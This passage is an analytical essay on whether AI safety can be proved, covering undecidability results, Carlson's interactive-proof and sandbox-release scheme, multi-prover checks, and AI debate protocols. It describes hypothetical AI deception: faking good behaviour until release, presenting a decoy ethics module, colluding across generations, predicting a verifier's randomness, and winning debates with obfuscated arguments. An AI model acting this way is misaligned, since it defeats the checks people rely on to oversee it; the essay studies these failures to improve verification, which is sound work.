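Other impossibility arguments concern whether anyone could check a finished system. Under Rice's theorem (1953), if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. "Never does harm" is such a property, if someone can define harm.

The proof uses an agent that runs an arbitrary program in the background and does harm if, and only if, that program halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether an agent does harm would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can. Melo and colleagues describe a more direct construction, in which an AI system contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

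*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues more broadly that no algorithm can certify general AI systems in a reasonable time while passing every safe system and never passing an unsafe one. If a system can receive unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem applies. If the guarantee only has to cover all finite systems, a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 applies. It shows that no algorithm can even list all the statements of basic formal logic that hold in every finite structure. Exhaustively checking a single finite system works in principle but can take impossibly long.

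Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that rewrite themselves. If a rule for rewriting programs turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule will change it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that adding AI supervisors would not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general and so needs a supervisor too. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably.

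### Systems designed for verification

These theorems are about algorithms that have to handle every program. For any one AI system, either the algorithm that always prints "safe" or the one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. The difficulty is finding out which, and people can sometimes do that by finding a proof. Programmers have proved that particular programs halt, even though Turing's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Similarly, no algorithm can list every truth about finite structures, but it is easy to prove that every finite queue has a last person.

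A developer can choose to build a system whose properties can be proved. Melo and colleagues recommend starting with components that have proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many systems that are certain to have the properties. A verifier that accepts only such systems is incomplete, because it will reject many safe ones, but this makes it less useful, not less safe. Rice's theorem does not settle the important question of whether any system as capable as an AGI would pass.

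The conclusion about self-modifying systems is too strong. Consider a rule that rewrites any program so that each of its outputs goes up by one, and call a program safe if it always outputs something and never outputs 13. The rule makes a program that always outputs 12 unsafe, so Gumbau Mezquita's theorem applies, and no algorithm can predict the effect of the rule on every program. But if the rule is applied repeatedly to a program that always outputs 14, the program will output 15, then 16, and so on, so it will keep changing forever and always be safe. A proof about a real AI system would be far harder, but it could also show that a property holds at the start and that every permitted change preserves it. Carlson's chain of proofs from one generation of AI to the next has this form.

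The argument about supervisors fails if the supervisor only has to check a proof that someone else supplies, because a proof checker can be a simple program.

Melo and colleagues also want AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network meets this condition because it does a fixed amount of computation on each input. If its inputs are L bits long, a verifier can try all 2^L of them and have a "judge function" accept or reject each output. In principle, this determines whether every output passes, but there are more than 10^2408 possible texts of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each. It takes less computation to run the judge function while the system is in use and replace each rejected output with a harmless default, so that every output passes whatever the network does.

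The filter is only as good as its judge function, which has to capture what people value. Melo and colleagues assume this function already exists. AI agents are harder to filter because they run a network in a loop. Each output might pass the filter while the whole sequence does harm, and the loop might never end. Melo and colleagues would force it to end after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned.

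Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee would have to hold for every finite configuration that a self-modifying system might turn into. That is a good objection if the system can turn into anything, but a developer can restrict the changes it may make. The objection that checking takes too much computation is more serious, since nobody can try 10^2408 inputs. However, it concerns the worst case, and a system designed for easy checking need not be close to it.

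### Random checks and entangled provers

Accepting a small probability of error does not get around Rice's theorem if the error has to stay small for every program. Suppose a verifier tosses 20 coins and gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3. Someone could run it on all 1,048,576 possible sequences of tosses and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. The same method works for any number of tosses, so tossing coins may make a verifier much faster, but it doesn't let the verifier decide anything that is undecidable without them.

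A single prover does not help with undecidable questions either, because IP = PSPACE limits it to problems that a computer could in principle solve alone. Two provers who cannot communicate can do far more if they share quantum entanglement, which correlates their answers in ways that no advance agreement could. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved in *MIP\*=RE* that, for any program that halts, such provers can convince a weak verifier that it does. MIP\* is the class of problems that entangled provers can handle, and RE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a search will eventually confirm.

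The provers could not always prove that a safe system is safe, even though they could always expose a dangerous one. The claim "This system will eventually do harm" belongs to RE because, if it is true, anyone can confirm it by running the system and waiting. The claim "This system will never do harm" does not belong to RE, since no amount of waiting confirms it.

Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, obtained the other half by changing the model of entanglement. In the usual model, each prover holds a separate part of a quantum system. In the commuting-operator model, both measure one shared system, provided only that the order of their measurements makes no difference. Lin proved that these provers can convince a verifier of exactly the claims in coRE, the class of claims whose negations are in RE. These include "this program never halts" and therefore "this system never does harm".

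At least one interactive proof therefore works for claims about "never", but nobody can use it. Physicists do not know whether the extra strategies are physically possible. Lin notes that a known game for telling the two models apart has on the order of 10^20 possible questions and answers, too many for an experiment. The theorem also assumes the provers have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has.

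### Guarantees for a limited time

A time limit of H steps makes safety decidable, because a verifier can in principle run the system for H steps on every possible input and check whether it does harm. In *Core Safety Values*, Nayebi claims that a randomised verifier can decide safety quickly, even when safety means that the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero.

It is very unlikely that a verifier could always determine quickly whether an agent's probability of misbehaviour is exactly zero. An agent could draw 100 random bits and misbehave only if they satisfy a certain logical formula. The verifier would then have to know whether any combination of the bits satisfies it, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method can determine this for every formula. Random sampling could show only that misbehaviour is rare.

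A proof with a time limit also doesn't cover what happens afterwards, so a system that waits until its certificate expires to cause harm can pass. People could keep renewing the certificate, provided they can still stop a system that fails. The certificate would therefore have to show that the off switch will still work when the period ends. This claim is at least limited in time, although it covers people's ability to use the switch as well as the wiring.

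### Unproved and unprovable

The lack of a soundness proof reflects the state of research, and mathematics rules out only some kinds of proof. No one can prove that a method learns people's goals from their behaviour without making assumptions about how people err. A proof that starts from such assumptions is possible, but people would have to defend the assumptions on other grounds. No algorithm can correctly judge the safety of every AI system either. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that, in any fixed formal framework rich enough for arithmetic, some safe programs cannot be proved safe, but a developer who encounters such a program can build a different one.

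No known theorem rules out proving that a particular, highly capable system has adopted certain goals and will keep them. Such a proof would require a precise statement of the goals and a good enough understanding of how the system works to reason about it. Researchers get neither from training today's largest neural networks.

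## Carlson's proposal: humans question a stronger AI in an interactive proof

In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson mostly assumes away the problems of stating goals precisely and understanding how a system works. She supposes that someone has written an AGI's ethics as a list of axioms, and that a control structure people can inspect determines what the AGI does. The remaining problem is that the AGI is far more capable than the people checking it.

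### Checking a system that nobody can predict

A more capable system may use methods that its checkers cannot reproduce. Carlson's model for checking such a system comes from quantum computing. A large quantum computer could factor numbers that no ordinary computer can factor in a reasonable time. Nobody could predict its answer, but anyone could multiply the factors to check it. Dorit Aharonov and Umesh Vazirani had argued that interactive proofs let ordinary computers check quantum ones well beyond problems like factoring. Carlson extends the idea to people checking AGI, and to each generation of AGI checking its successor.

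Roman Yampolskiy had argued that people cannot predict everything a smarter system will decide, since anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as smart. Carlson replies that a verifier can still establish facts about whole classes of behaviour, with a small probability of error. This seems right, since a chess beginner who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still check that they are all legal. But the beginner can do this because the rules of chess are short and exact, and multiplying factors to check a factorization works for the same reason.

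Carlson lists four necessary conditions for an interactive proof of safety:

1. Identify a property of the AGI to prove, such as value alignment.
2. Find or invent an interactive proof method for that property.
3. Represent the property in a form the method can handle.
4. Use a source of random numbers that suits the method.

The primality test meets all four. For AGI, most of the difficulty is in defining the property and representing it as a formula. Once someone has a formula, IP = PSPACE provides a way to prove a huge range of claims interactively, at least in theory.

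An AGI could be good at predicting the verifier's random numbers, which would let it get a false claim accepted. In the earlier example, the prover falsely claimed that "x or y" is true in four cases, with arithmetic modulo 101. The true polynomial in the first round was x + 1, but the prover sent 2x + 1, and the verifier exposed the lie by picking x = 7. A prover who knew that 7 was coming could have sent 32x + 87. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, as the false claim requires, and at 7 it equals 8, just like the true polynomial. The prover could then answer honestly in the remaining rounds, and the verifier would accept. Carlson mentions techniques for getting good randomness out of biased sources, but they don't help if the prover can see the verifier's computer.

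Carlson also requires that the AGI's control system belong to a provably reliable class. This amounts to a fifth condition, and it excludes most AI systems built so far.

### Alignment as voluntary exchange

Carlson radically simplifies the property to be proved. If no single set of ethics suits everybody, any set chosen for everybody will be forced on some people. Carlson therefore classifies all dealings between agents as either aligned, if they are voluntary and free of fraud, or misaligned, if at least one agent forces its values on another. The claim that enforcing voluntary, honest exchange would solve value alignment depends on this division.

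The idea comes from an earlier paper, *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, in which Carlson (2019) argued that value is subjective and that a third party who blocks an exchange two others want is imposing its own values on them. This view is attractive for a proof because a verifier would need to know only whether people consented and whether anyone deceived them, and would not need a theory of the good life.

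But two parties can consent to a deal that harms a third. If a factory and its customers agree on a sale, the neighbours still breathe the smoke. Carlson could count the smoke as force, but would then need a rule for which side effects count. That is close to the question of where one person's property ends, which the definition was meant to avoid. An AI system could also satisfy the definition without benefiting anyone, simply by never dealing with anybody.

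In 2019, Carlson acknowledged other gaps. The rule does not address an AI system so persuasive that it doesn't need fraud. Such a system might gain unlimited control over resources through market deals by convincing enough people that they would benefit. The paper offers "no guaranteed solution" for the scenario in which robots replace people at work, and it exempts the police and the military from the ban on force. These are large exceptions. A system seeking power might gain it through persuasion and purchases while every transaction passed the test.

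"Voluntary" is also hard to turn into a formula, because whether someone agreed freely depends on what they knew and what else they could have done. A verifier would have to ask people about this, but the single-prover protocol requires a formula.

### A robot's behaviour as prime numbers

Carlson's main example of a representation uses a behaviour tree, a kind of flowchart for controlling game characters and robots. A "fallback" node tries its branches in order until one succeeds, and a "sequence" node runs its branches in order until one fails.

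The example is a cartoon robot whose top-level fallback node has four branches. If a human is approaching, the robot keeps a safe distance. If a human asks for help with a task, it begins a log, then checks whether the task is moral and whether it is ethical. If its energy is low, it looks for a power station. Otherwise it wanders.

Carlson assigns a different prime number to each type of node, condition and action, using the 14 primes from 2 to 43. Fallback is 2, sequence is 3, "Is task ethical?" is 31 and "Wander" is 43. Each path down the tree is represented by the product of the primes along it. Carlson calculates the product for the path to the ethical test, and the other products in the table are calculated from the same primes.

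| The path ends at | Primes along the path | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Wander | 2, 43 | 86 |
| Keep a safe distance | 2, 3, 17 | 102 |
| Seek power station | 2, 3, 41 | 246 |
| Begin log | 2, 3, 3, 23 | 414 |
| Is task ethical? | 2, 3, 3, 31 | 558 |

Every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so someone who sees 558 can recover the nodes 2, 3, 3 and 31. Carlson treats the axioms and rules of an ethical system in the same way. Permitted behaviours are numbers "not relatively prime to the axioms and transformation rules (i.e., composites)", while forbidden behaviours are numbers that share no factor with the listed primes. This encoding is meant to turn questions about behaviour into number theory, so that a verifier can use probabilistic tests such as Rabin's.

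### Why the primality test adds nothing

Sharing a factor with the listed primes, being composite, and being a path in the tree are three different properties. Suppose, for example, that 47 stands for locking the doors and 53 for cutting the phone line, and that neither action is in the robot's tree.

| Number | Factors | Composite? | Shares a listed prime? | Path in the tree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
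| 558 | 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 94 | 2 × 47 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2491 | 47 × 53 | Yes | No | No |
| 258 | 2 × 3 × 43 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 43 | 43 | No | Yes | No, but it is a permitted action |

The number 94 encodes the path to wandering, with "wander" replaced by "lock the doors". It shares the factor 2 with the axioms, so it counts as permitted. Sharing a factor is a very weak requirement, since about 86% of whole numbers are divisible by at least one of the 14 primes. The number 2491 is entirely outside the system, but it is composite, so a primality test gives the same result for it as for 558. The number for "wander" alone is prime, so a primality test would group it with the forbidden behaviours.

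A further step in Carlson's procedure catches the worst of these. The verifier picks a behaviour at random and the prover tests whether its number is prime. If the number is composite, the prover must also derive the behaviour from the axioms and rules. No derivation exists for 94 or 2491, because 47 and 53 are not on the list and no other primes multiply to give either number. For 258, the prover could offer the listed primes 2, 3 and 43, and the verifier would have to look at the tree to see that no sequence node leads to wandering.

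But a verifier that has the derivation doesn't need the primality test. It can check the derivation step by step, without randomness or prime numbers. Even without a derivation, the verifier could divide by each of the 14 primes. Carlson observes that this is fast, so a weak verifier can do it without help from a stronger prover.

Carlson does say that the verifier screens the behaviours beforehand to ensure that all are well-formed formulas. If "well-formed" means built from the listed symbols, this screening excludes 94 and 2491, but it also excludes every other behaviour the test was supposed to forbid. In a variant with the same problem, the verifier multiplies several primes from the list and asks the prover whether the product is prime, although the verifier already knows that it isn't.

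Multiplication also loses the order of the steps. If 31 stands for checking the ethics of a task and 59 for carrying it out, a robot that checks before acting and one that checks afterwards both get 31 × 59 = 1829. Carlson notices this loss and calls it irrelevant to whether a number is composite. That is true, but the order clearly matters for safety, which is a reason to doubt that compositeness is the right thing to test.

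An older encoding, which Kurt Gödel used for his incompleteness theorem, would keep the order of the steps. It uses the steps as exponents of successive primes, so the path (2, 3, 3, 31) becomes 2² × 3³ × 5³ × 7³¹. But every path would then have a composite number, so a primality test could not distinguish safe paths from unsafe ones.

Even a perfect encoding would not capture the important part, which is how the robot answers the question "Is task ethical?". The number 558 shows only that the robot reaches that question. The procedure inside that node could approve every task, and the product would still be 558.

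Carlson's suggestion of writing the tree as a logical formula is more promising. The prover could then claim that the robot takes some forbidden action in zero situations, and the verifier could check this count with the protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. They would count modulo a prime larger than the number of situations, so that a nonzero count could not leave remainder zero. For a small tree this would be unnecessary, since the verifier could follow every path by hand. It would help if the conditions interacted in ways too complicated for anyone to follow, provided that the prover could manage the computation.

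### Detecting a forged ethics module

Carlson's other worked-out method checks whether anyone has tampered with an AGI's ethics. One added rule, such as "terminate all agents using resources inefficiently", could be disastrous and might affect only one situation in 2^100. The method applies to read-once branching programs, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions in which no question appears twice on any path.

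Lecture notes from UMass Amherst show how to turn a program's flowchart into a polynomial. The construction starts with 1 at the top. Wherever the flowchart asks question x, it multiplies by x on the "yes" branch and by 1 - x on the "no" branch. The polynomial is the sum of everything that arrives at the exit marked 1. Two programs that always give the same answer have the same polynomial, so a verifier can compare them at a random point. With m questions and a field of f elements, the polynomials of two programs that sometimes give different answers agree at a random point with probability at most m/f. Carlson therefore asks for a field with at least 3m elements, which keeps the error of one round to 1/3 or less. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 24* (2020) covers the same theorem, following the textbook by Michael Sipser that Carlson relied on.

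Suppose a genuine module lets a robot proceed only if a task is both moral (x) and ethical (y). Its polynomial is xy. A forged version also lets the robot proceed if the task is neither, which changes one case in four and makes the polynomial xy + (1 - x)(1 - y). With two questions, the field needs at least 6 elements, so this example uses arithmetic modulo 7. At x = 3 and y = 5, the genuine module gives 1 and the forgery gives 2, so the verifier rejects the forgery. The two polynomials agree at only 13 of the 49 points. In practice, the verifier would use a much larger field, which makes the chance of accepting a forgery negligible.

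As Carlson writes the procedure, the prover evaluates both polynomials, and the verifier accepts if the values match. A dishonest prover could pass every time by reporting the same number twice. To prevent this, the verifier has to evaluate the polynomials itself, which is easy because it takes only one pass through each flowchart. The procedure is then an ordinary randomised test, which is sound but needs no prover.

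The test also works only for programs that never check the same variable twice on one path. If a flowchart checks x twice on a path, its polynomial contains x² where an equivalent flowchart has x. These are equal only at 0 and 1, so modulo 7 the test would reject a faithful copy at five of the seven possible values of x. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast test exists for branching programs in general. A powerful prover could help there by using the counting protocol to show that the number of situations in which the two programs differ is zero.

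Carlson builds the check into a procedure for releasing an AGI from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing:

1. Developers produce a safe ethics module by simulation in the sandbox.
2. They store a reference copy on a distributed ledger, a database that many computers hold in common and that nobody can change without wide agreement.
3. Every AGI of the same class receives a copy of the module.
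4. An AGI that wants to leave the sandbox, or to use a restricted technology, presents its identity credentials and its copy.
5. A smart contract, which is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, compares that copy with the reference and grants permission if they match.

If the copy only has to be identical to the reference, the contract could compare them bit by bit. The polynomial test is useful when an AGI has rewritten its module in another form, as self-improving systems might well do, and claims that the module still does the same thing.

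A match shows that the module is equivalent to the reference copy, but not that the reference copy is good. The only evidence for that comes from the simulation in step 1. Carlson had listed the standard objections to sandboxes in 2019: an AGI might fake good behaviour until its release, it might break out, and an immature system's behaviour might not predict how its more advanced successors will behave. The check also can't show that the module controls what the AGI does, because a dishonest AGI could keep a perfect copy to present on request and act on something else.

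### Several provers who cannot talk

Interactive proofs become much more powerful when the verifier questions two provers separately, just as police separate suspects to make a story harder to keep straight. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but may not communicate once the questions start. A verifier with limited computing power can then check any claim in the class NEXP, which includes claims whose written proofs are exponentially long.

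A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard. To detect this, the verifier can ask one prover 100 questions and ask a second prover just one of them, chosen at random. The second prover does not hear the other 99 questions, so its answer cannot depend on them. If the first prover has changed even one answer to suit the conversation, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of catching the mismatch. If the first prover does this in every one of 1,000 independent repetitions, its chance of escaping detection is at most about 4 in 100,000.

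Bostrom suggested comparing answers from AI systems that cannot communicate, and Carlson presents multi-prover proofs as the rigorous version of that idea. In Carlson's procedure, developers start several identical AGIs in different conditions so that their internal states soon diverge. Verifiers then ask all of them to derive the same randomly chosen behaviours. The derivations will differ, but they should stay within known limits if the ethics module is sound.

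Agreement among copies is weaker evidence than the theory of multi-prover proofs might suggest. Identical systems are likely to share their flaws, and if they all have the same wrong idea of what is ethical, their answers will be consistent. The theorem about NEXP holds even when provers conspire in advance, because the verifier combines the cross-check with a test of the answers against a formal claim. Without such a claim, the cross-check can only expose provers that contradict each other, so it would miss two that had agreed on the same lie.

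People would also have to keep the provers from communicating with each other. This is simply assumed in the mathematics, but enforcing it among several superintelligences on networked computers would be a hard security problem.

### Passing safety on to the next generation

Carlson's chain of proofs, in which each generation of AGI checks its successor, needs some way to stop a successor that fails. In the 2019 paper, Carlson proposed licensing. A new generation could not run without certain algorithms and hardware that belong to the old one, and the old one would license them only to a successor that met its standards. Carlson modeled this on cell division. A cell stops dividing by default and continues only when it has passed tests that switch off the stop signal.

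An interactive proof fits this arrangement well as a way to decide whether to grant the licence, but it doesn't enforce the decision. A much more capable successor might steal the licensed parts or invent replacements for them. The older generation's veto is therefore least secure when the gap in ability is large, which is also when the case for using interactive proofs is strongest.

Carlson points out that each generation of AGI has a selfish reason to check the next, since its successor might switch it off. But that is a reason to make sure the successor is safe for AGIs, not necessarily for humans. Each generation will be safe for humans only if human safety is part of the property that every generation proves, and only if every verifier honestly cares about it. Interactive proofs give no protection against a dishonest verifier. If the first and second generations have a common interest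 in deceiving people, the first can certify whatever the second wants.

Carlson expects that advanced generations of AI may use proof methods that are "complex and difficult or impossible for humans to understand". People therefore could not easily check the later links themselves, and after the first link they would be relying on the induction alone.

### What an error of 2^-100 would mean for a behaviour

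According to Carlson's corrected reading of a 2^-100 error bound, we should expect just one false positive, an unsafe behaviour that passes, in 2^100 tests. This is the worst case, which occurs only if every behaviour tested is unsafe and the test errs as often as the bound allows. If one in 1,000 behaviours is unsafe, we should expect at most 0.001 false positives in the same number of tests.

As with primality, how far to trust a pass depends on how likely the behaviour was to be unsafe before the test. Suppose a weaker test always passes safe behaviours and passes unsafe ones with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. If one behaviour in 1,000 is unsafe, the probability that a behaviour that passes is unsafe is at most about one in a million. If 999 in 1,000 are unsafe, the probability is up to 49%. Reducing the error to 2^-100 makes both figures negligible.

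Carlson concludes that we can rely on the test if the number of potential behaviours is far smaller than 2^100. The paper's own formula implies that it never would be. The number of ways a system can respond is the number of possible outputs raised to the power of the number of possible inputs. A device with ten yes-or-no sensors and one switch has 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs and two outputs, so it has 2^1,024 possible behaviours.

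Running a test with error 1/4 for 550 rounds on each behaviour would make even one mistake across all 2^1,024 behaviours extremely unlikely, but nobody can test that many behaviours. Carlson's verifier samples behaviours at random, and repeating the test on the sampled ones reveals nothing about the rest. If one behaviour in a billion is unsafe, a random sample of a million will miss all the unsafe ones 99.9% of the time.

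The axioms are also open to doubt. Suppose someone thinks a robot has a 50% chance of following its written ethics in every situation, and that those ethics have an 80% chance of being good enough to keep people safe. If the two are independent and safety requires both, that person should think the robot has a 40% chance of being safe. Even a flawless proof that the robot follows its ethics would raise this only to 80%.

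Carlson concedes most of this, saying in passing that ethical axioms "cannot in general at present" be described precisely. If they never can be, Carlson expects the tests to make unethical behaviour less likely, "perhaps falling short of virtual certainty and not proving safety". The same goes for dangers that nobody has thought to list. This claim is much more modest than the paper's title, but it fits the paper's conclusion that the methods are not sufficient. It makes them a kind of quality control.

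### A neural network has no behaviour tree

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which have billions of numerical parameters and no node marked "Is task ethical?", so Carlson's encoding has nothing to attach primes to. Part of the proposal would still work. A network's output is the result of a long but fixed calculation, so a prover could show that a certain output came from a certain network. Anyone could also check that the parameters match a reference copy, but neither the proof nor the check would show that the network is safe.

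Developers could put a network inside a behaviour tree and let it answer the ethical question. A proof about the tree could then guarantee that the robot never starts a task without asking the network. But if the network wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful tasks, the robot will go ahead with those tasks, even if the proof about the tree has an error of 2^-100.

The alternative is to turn the network into something that people can reason about. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose combining formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a trained network has learned. They argue that advanced AI will soon make this feasible, and that it is the only path to AGI that is guaranteed to be safe and under control. Tegmark has since conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted as code grows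 with its intelligence. If so, the most dangerous systems would be the easiest to replace with verified programs, although knowledge of how to behave well may be among the last things to be extracted. The verified programs would also come with ordinary proofs, so an interactive proof would add little.

No one seems to have published a reply to Carlson's paper. Carlson has since returned to the 2019 programme more than to interactive proofs. In 2025, Carlson recommended game theory for keeping many AI agents safe and proposed that AI gradually take over the development of law, with human oversight.

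*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that in general a proof about an AI system may not hold for what the system actually does, because people may be wrong about how the world works. In computer security, for example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the neighbouring rows, so a program can misbehave even though the proof about its code is correct. The objection is fair but somewhat premature for Carlson's proposal, because the proofs described there do not yet cover the robot's answer to even one ethical question.

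## Debate: two AI systems argue before a human judge

Carlson's encoding fails at the node marked "Is task ethical?", because nobody can write human judgement as a formula. But people can answer such questions one at a time. In computer science, an oracle is a source that answers queries without showing how it reached the answers. If a verifier could query people as an oracle during an interactive proof, it would not need a formula for ethics.

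### Why one prover is not enough

In the protocol behind IP = PSPACE, the verifier ends by evaluating a polynomial at random numbers. For the formula "x or y", it put in x = 7 and y = 20 and got 89. Suppose a person's opinion replaces the formula. Let x be 1 if the people affected by an action consent, let y be 1 if the action is reversible, and let the person approve unless both are 0. The verifier can ask the person about x = 1 and y = 0, but it can't meaningfully ask about x = 7 and y = 20, because those values don't describe any action.

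The verifier could calculate the value from the answers to the four real questions. At (7, 20), the polynomial is a weighted sum of those answers, and the three cases the person approves contribute -133, -120 and 140. They add up to -113, which is 89 modulo 101, as before. But changing any answer would change the sum, so the verifier needs them all. If the person's opinion depends on 100 yes-or-no facts, the verifier needs answers to 2^100 questions.

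A cleverer protocol would not solve this in general. A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle. Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, since it fails with probability 1 for an oracle whose answers are chosen at random. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras conclude in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the standard theory of interactive proofs covers only tasks with precise mathematical definitions. A random oracle is a crude model of a person, though, because people's answers have patterns. A single-prover proof might exploit such a pattern, but someone would first have to know the pattern.

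Suppose a prover claims that people would approve of what a system does in all 2^100 situations, but there is one exception. A verifier that asks about a few thousand situations will almost certainly miss it. A second prover trying to refute the claim can name the exception, so the verifier has to ask about only that situation.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a way of training AI systems. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, and developers train both by having them play this game many times. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

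In one example, two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. The first recommends Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only this small point about passports, instead of comparing everything about the two places.

The mathematical version uses statements of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z…", ending in a condition that a judge can check quickly. One system, the proponent, chooses each value introduced by "there is", and the other, the opponent, chooses each value introduced by "for every". The proponent can always win if the statement is true, and the opponent can if it is false. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form, so a judge with little time can get the right answer to any of them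 by watching two perfect players. The judge checks the final condition only for a real case, never for a meaningless value such as a consent of 7, so the condition can include questions to people, and the theorem, DEBATE = PSPACE, relativises.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the example of counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose the proponent claims that there are 26. The opponent asks for a separate count for each half of the range. At least one of these counts must be wrong, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong count and splits it again.

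| Range in dispute | True count | Proponent's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 |
| 89–94 | 1 | 2 |
| 89–91 | 1 | 2 |
| 90–91 | 0 | 1 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to notice that 91 is 7 × 13. For a range up to 2^100, the debate takes 100 splits instead of seven. The same method would also work for counting how many clauses in a huge contract a lawyer would call unfair, and the lawyer would have to read only one clause.

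The guarantee is weaker than that of an interactive proof in that the judge relies on the opponent, not on coin tosses. If the opponent can't tell which half of the range contains the error, or if the two systems secretly cooperate, the false claim stands. Giving them opposite rewards discourages cooperation only if they care about winning the game.

Perfect play can also take an impossible amount of computation. The best method Irving and colleagues knew for exactly counting the primes up to 2^n takes about 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 400 that is 2^200 steps, so no real opponent could play the game this way.

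### Reducing the honest side's work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed "doubly-efficient" debate so that the honest system needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the proponent writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent names a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has a million steps, an honest opponent has to go through all of them, but the judge checks only one.

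People disagree, so another version treats each human answer as random. In one example, a system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and must exclude clearly flawed ones. For each study, the system states what share of people would call it flawed, say three quarters. If the opponent disputes this, people judge the study, and the system wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

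This version has error probabilities like those of an interactive proof. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Taking the majority verdict of about 3,500 independent debates brings the error probability below 2^-100. Irving and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check a version of this theorem.

The number of human answers needed does not grow with the length of the argument, but it is large. It depends on K, which measures how much the final conclusion can shift when people's answers shift slightly. Even for K = 1, the protocol as published requires about 20 million human answers to one disputed question. The proof only needed the number to stay fixed as the argument gets longer, so a better protocol may need far fewer.

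Repetition also removes only random error. If most people share a mistaken belief about what makes a study flawed, asking 20 million of them will confirm the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that how to handle errors in human judgement on some questions is an open problem.

A more basic limitation is that someone has to write the complete argument. For a large computer program, this would mean explaining why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. A system trained on millions of examples may correctly predict that a design will fail without having any such argument. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations that consult an oracle, but the original hope for debate was to avoid writing out the whole argument.

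### Obfuscated arguments

While at OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving hired Beth Barnes to test debate with people playing the AI systems. As Irving recalled in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found several ways for a liar to win and changed the rules to stop all but one. In that one, the liar would give a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the liar would reply that anyone who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

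There is a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose both debaters know that a bridge is unsafe, one of them has to argue that it is safe, and neither can find out what kind of ground it stands on. The liar makes two claims:

- The bridge stands on clay.
- If the bridge stands on clay, it is safe.

The first claim is false if the ground is not clay, and the second is false if it is. The other claim is true in each case, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So exactly one claim is false, and nobody in the debate knows which. The liar can split each claim in two in the same way, using a new unknown fact each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

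If one of an argument's 1,024 claims is false, an opponent who has to guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking it. A judge who checks claims at random would have to read 973 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. The judge can't simply reject every long argument, because an honest one with 1,024 true claims looks the same under a spot check.

Primality gives a purely mathematical example. Let N be the product of two huge primes. Rabin's test quickly makes both systems practically certain that N is composite. A dishonest system can still argue that N is prime by splitting the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor of N. To say which of the ten claims is false, the opponent would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and no fast way of finding out is publicly known. The opponent could win here by showing the judge Rabin's test, but in the physics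 debates, people often knew that an answer was wrong from experience that they could not turn into a short proof.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes the opponent an estimator, which only has to give reasonable probabilities and no longer has to find the mistake. The prover has to show that those probabilities are wrong.

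1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more likely the estimator thought the prover's answer was.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
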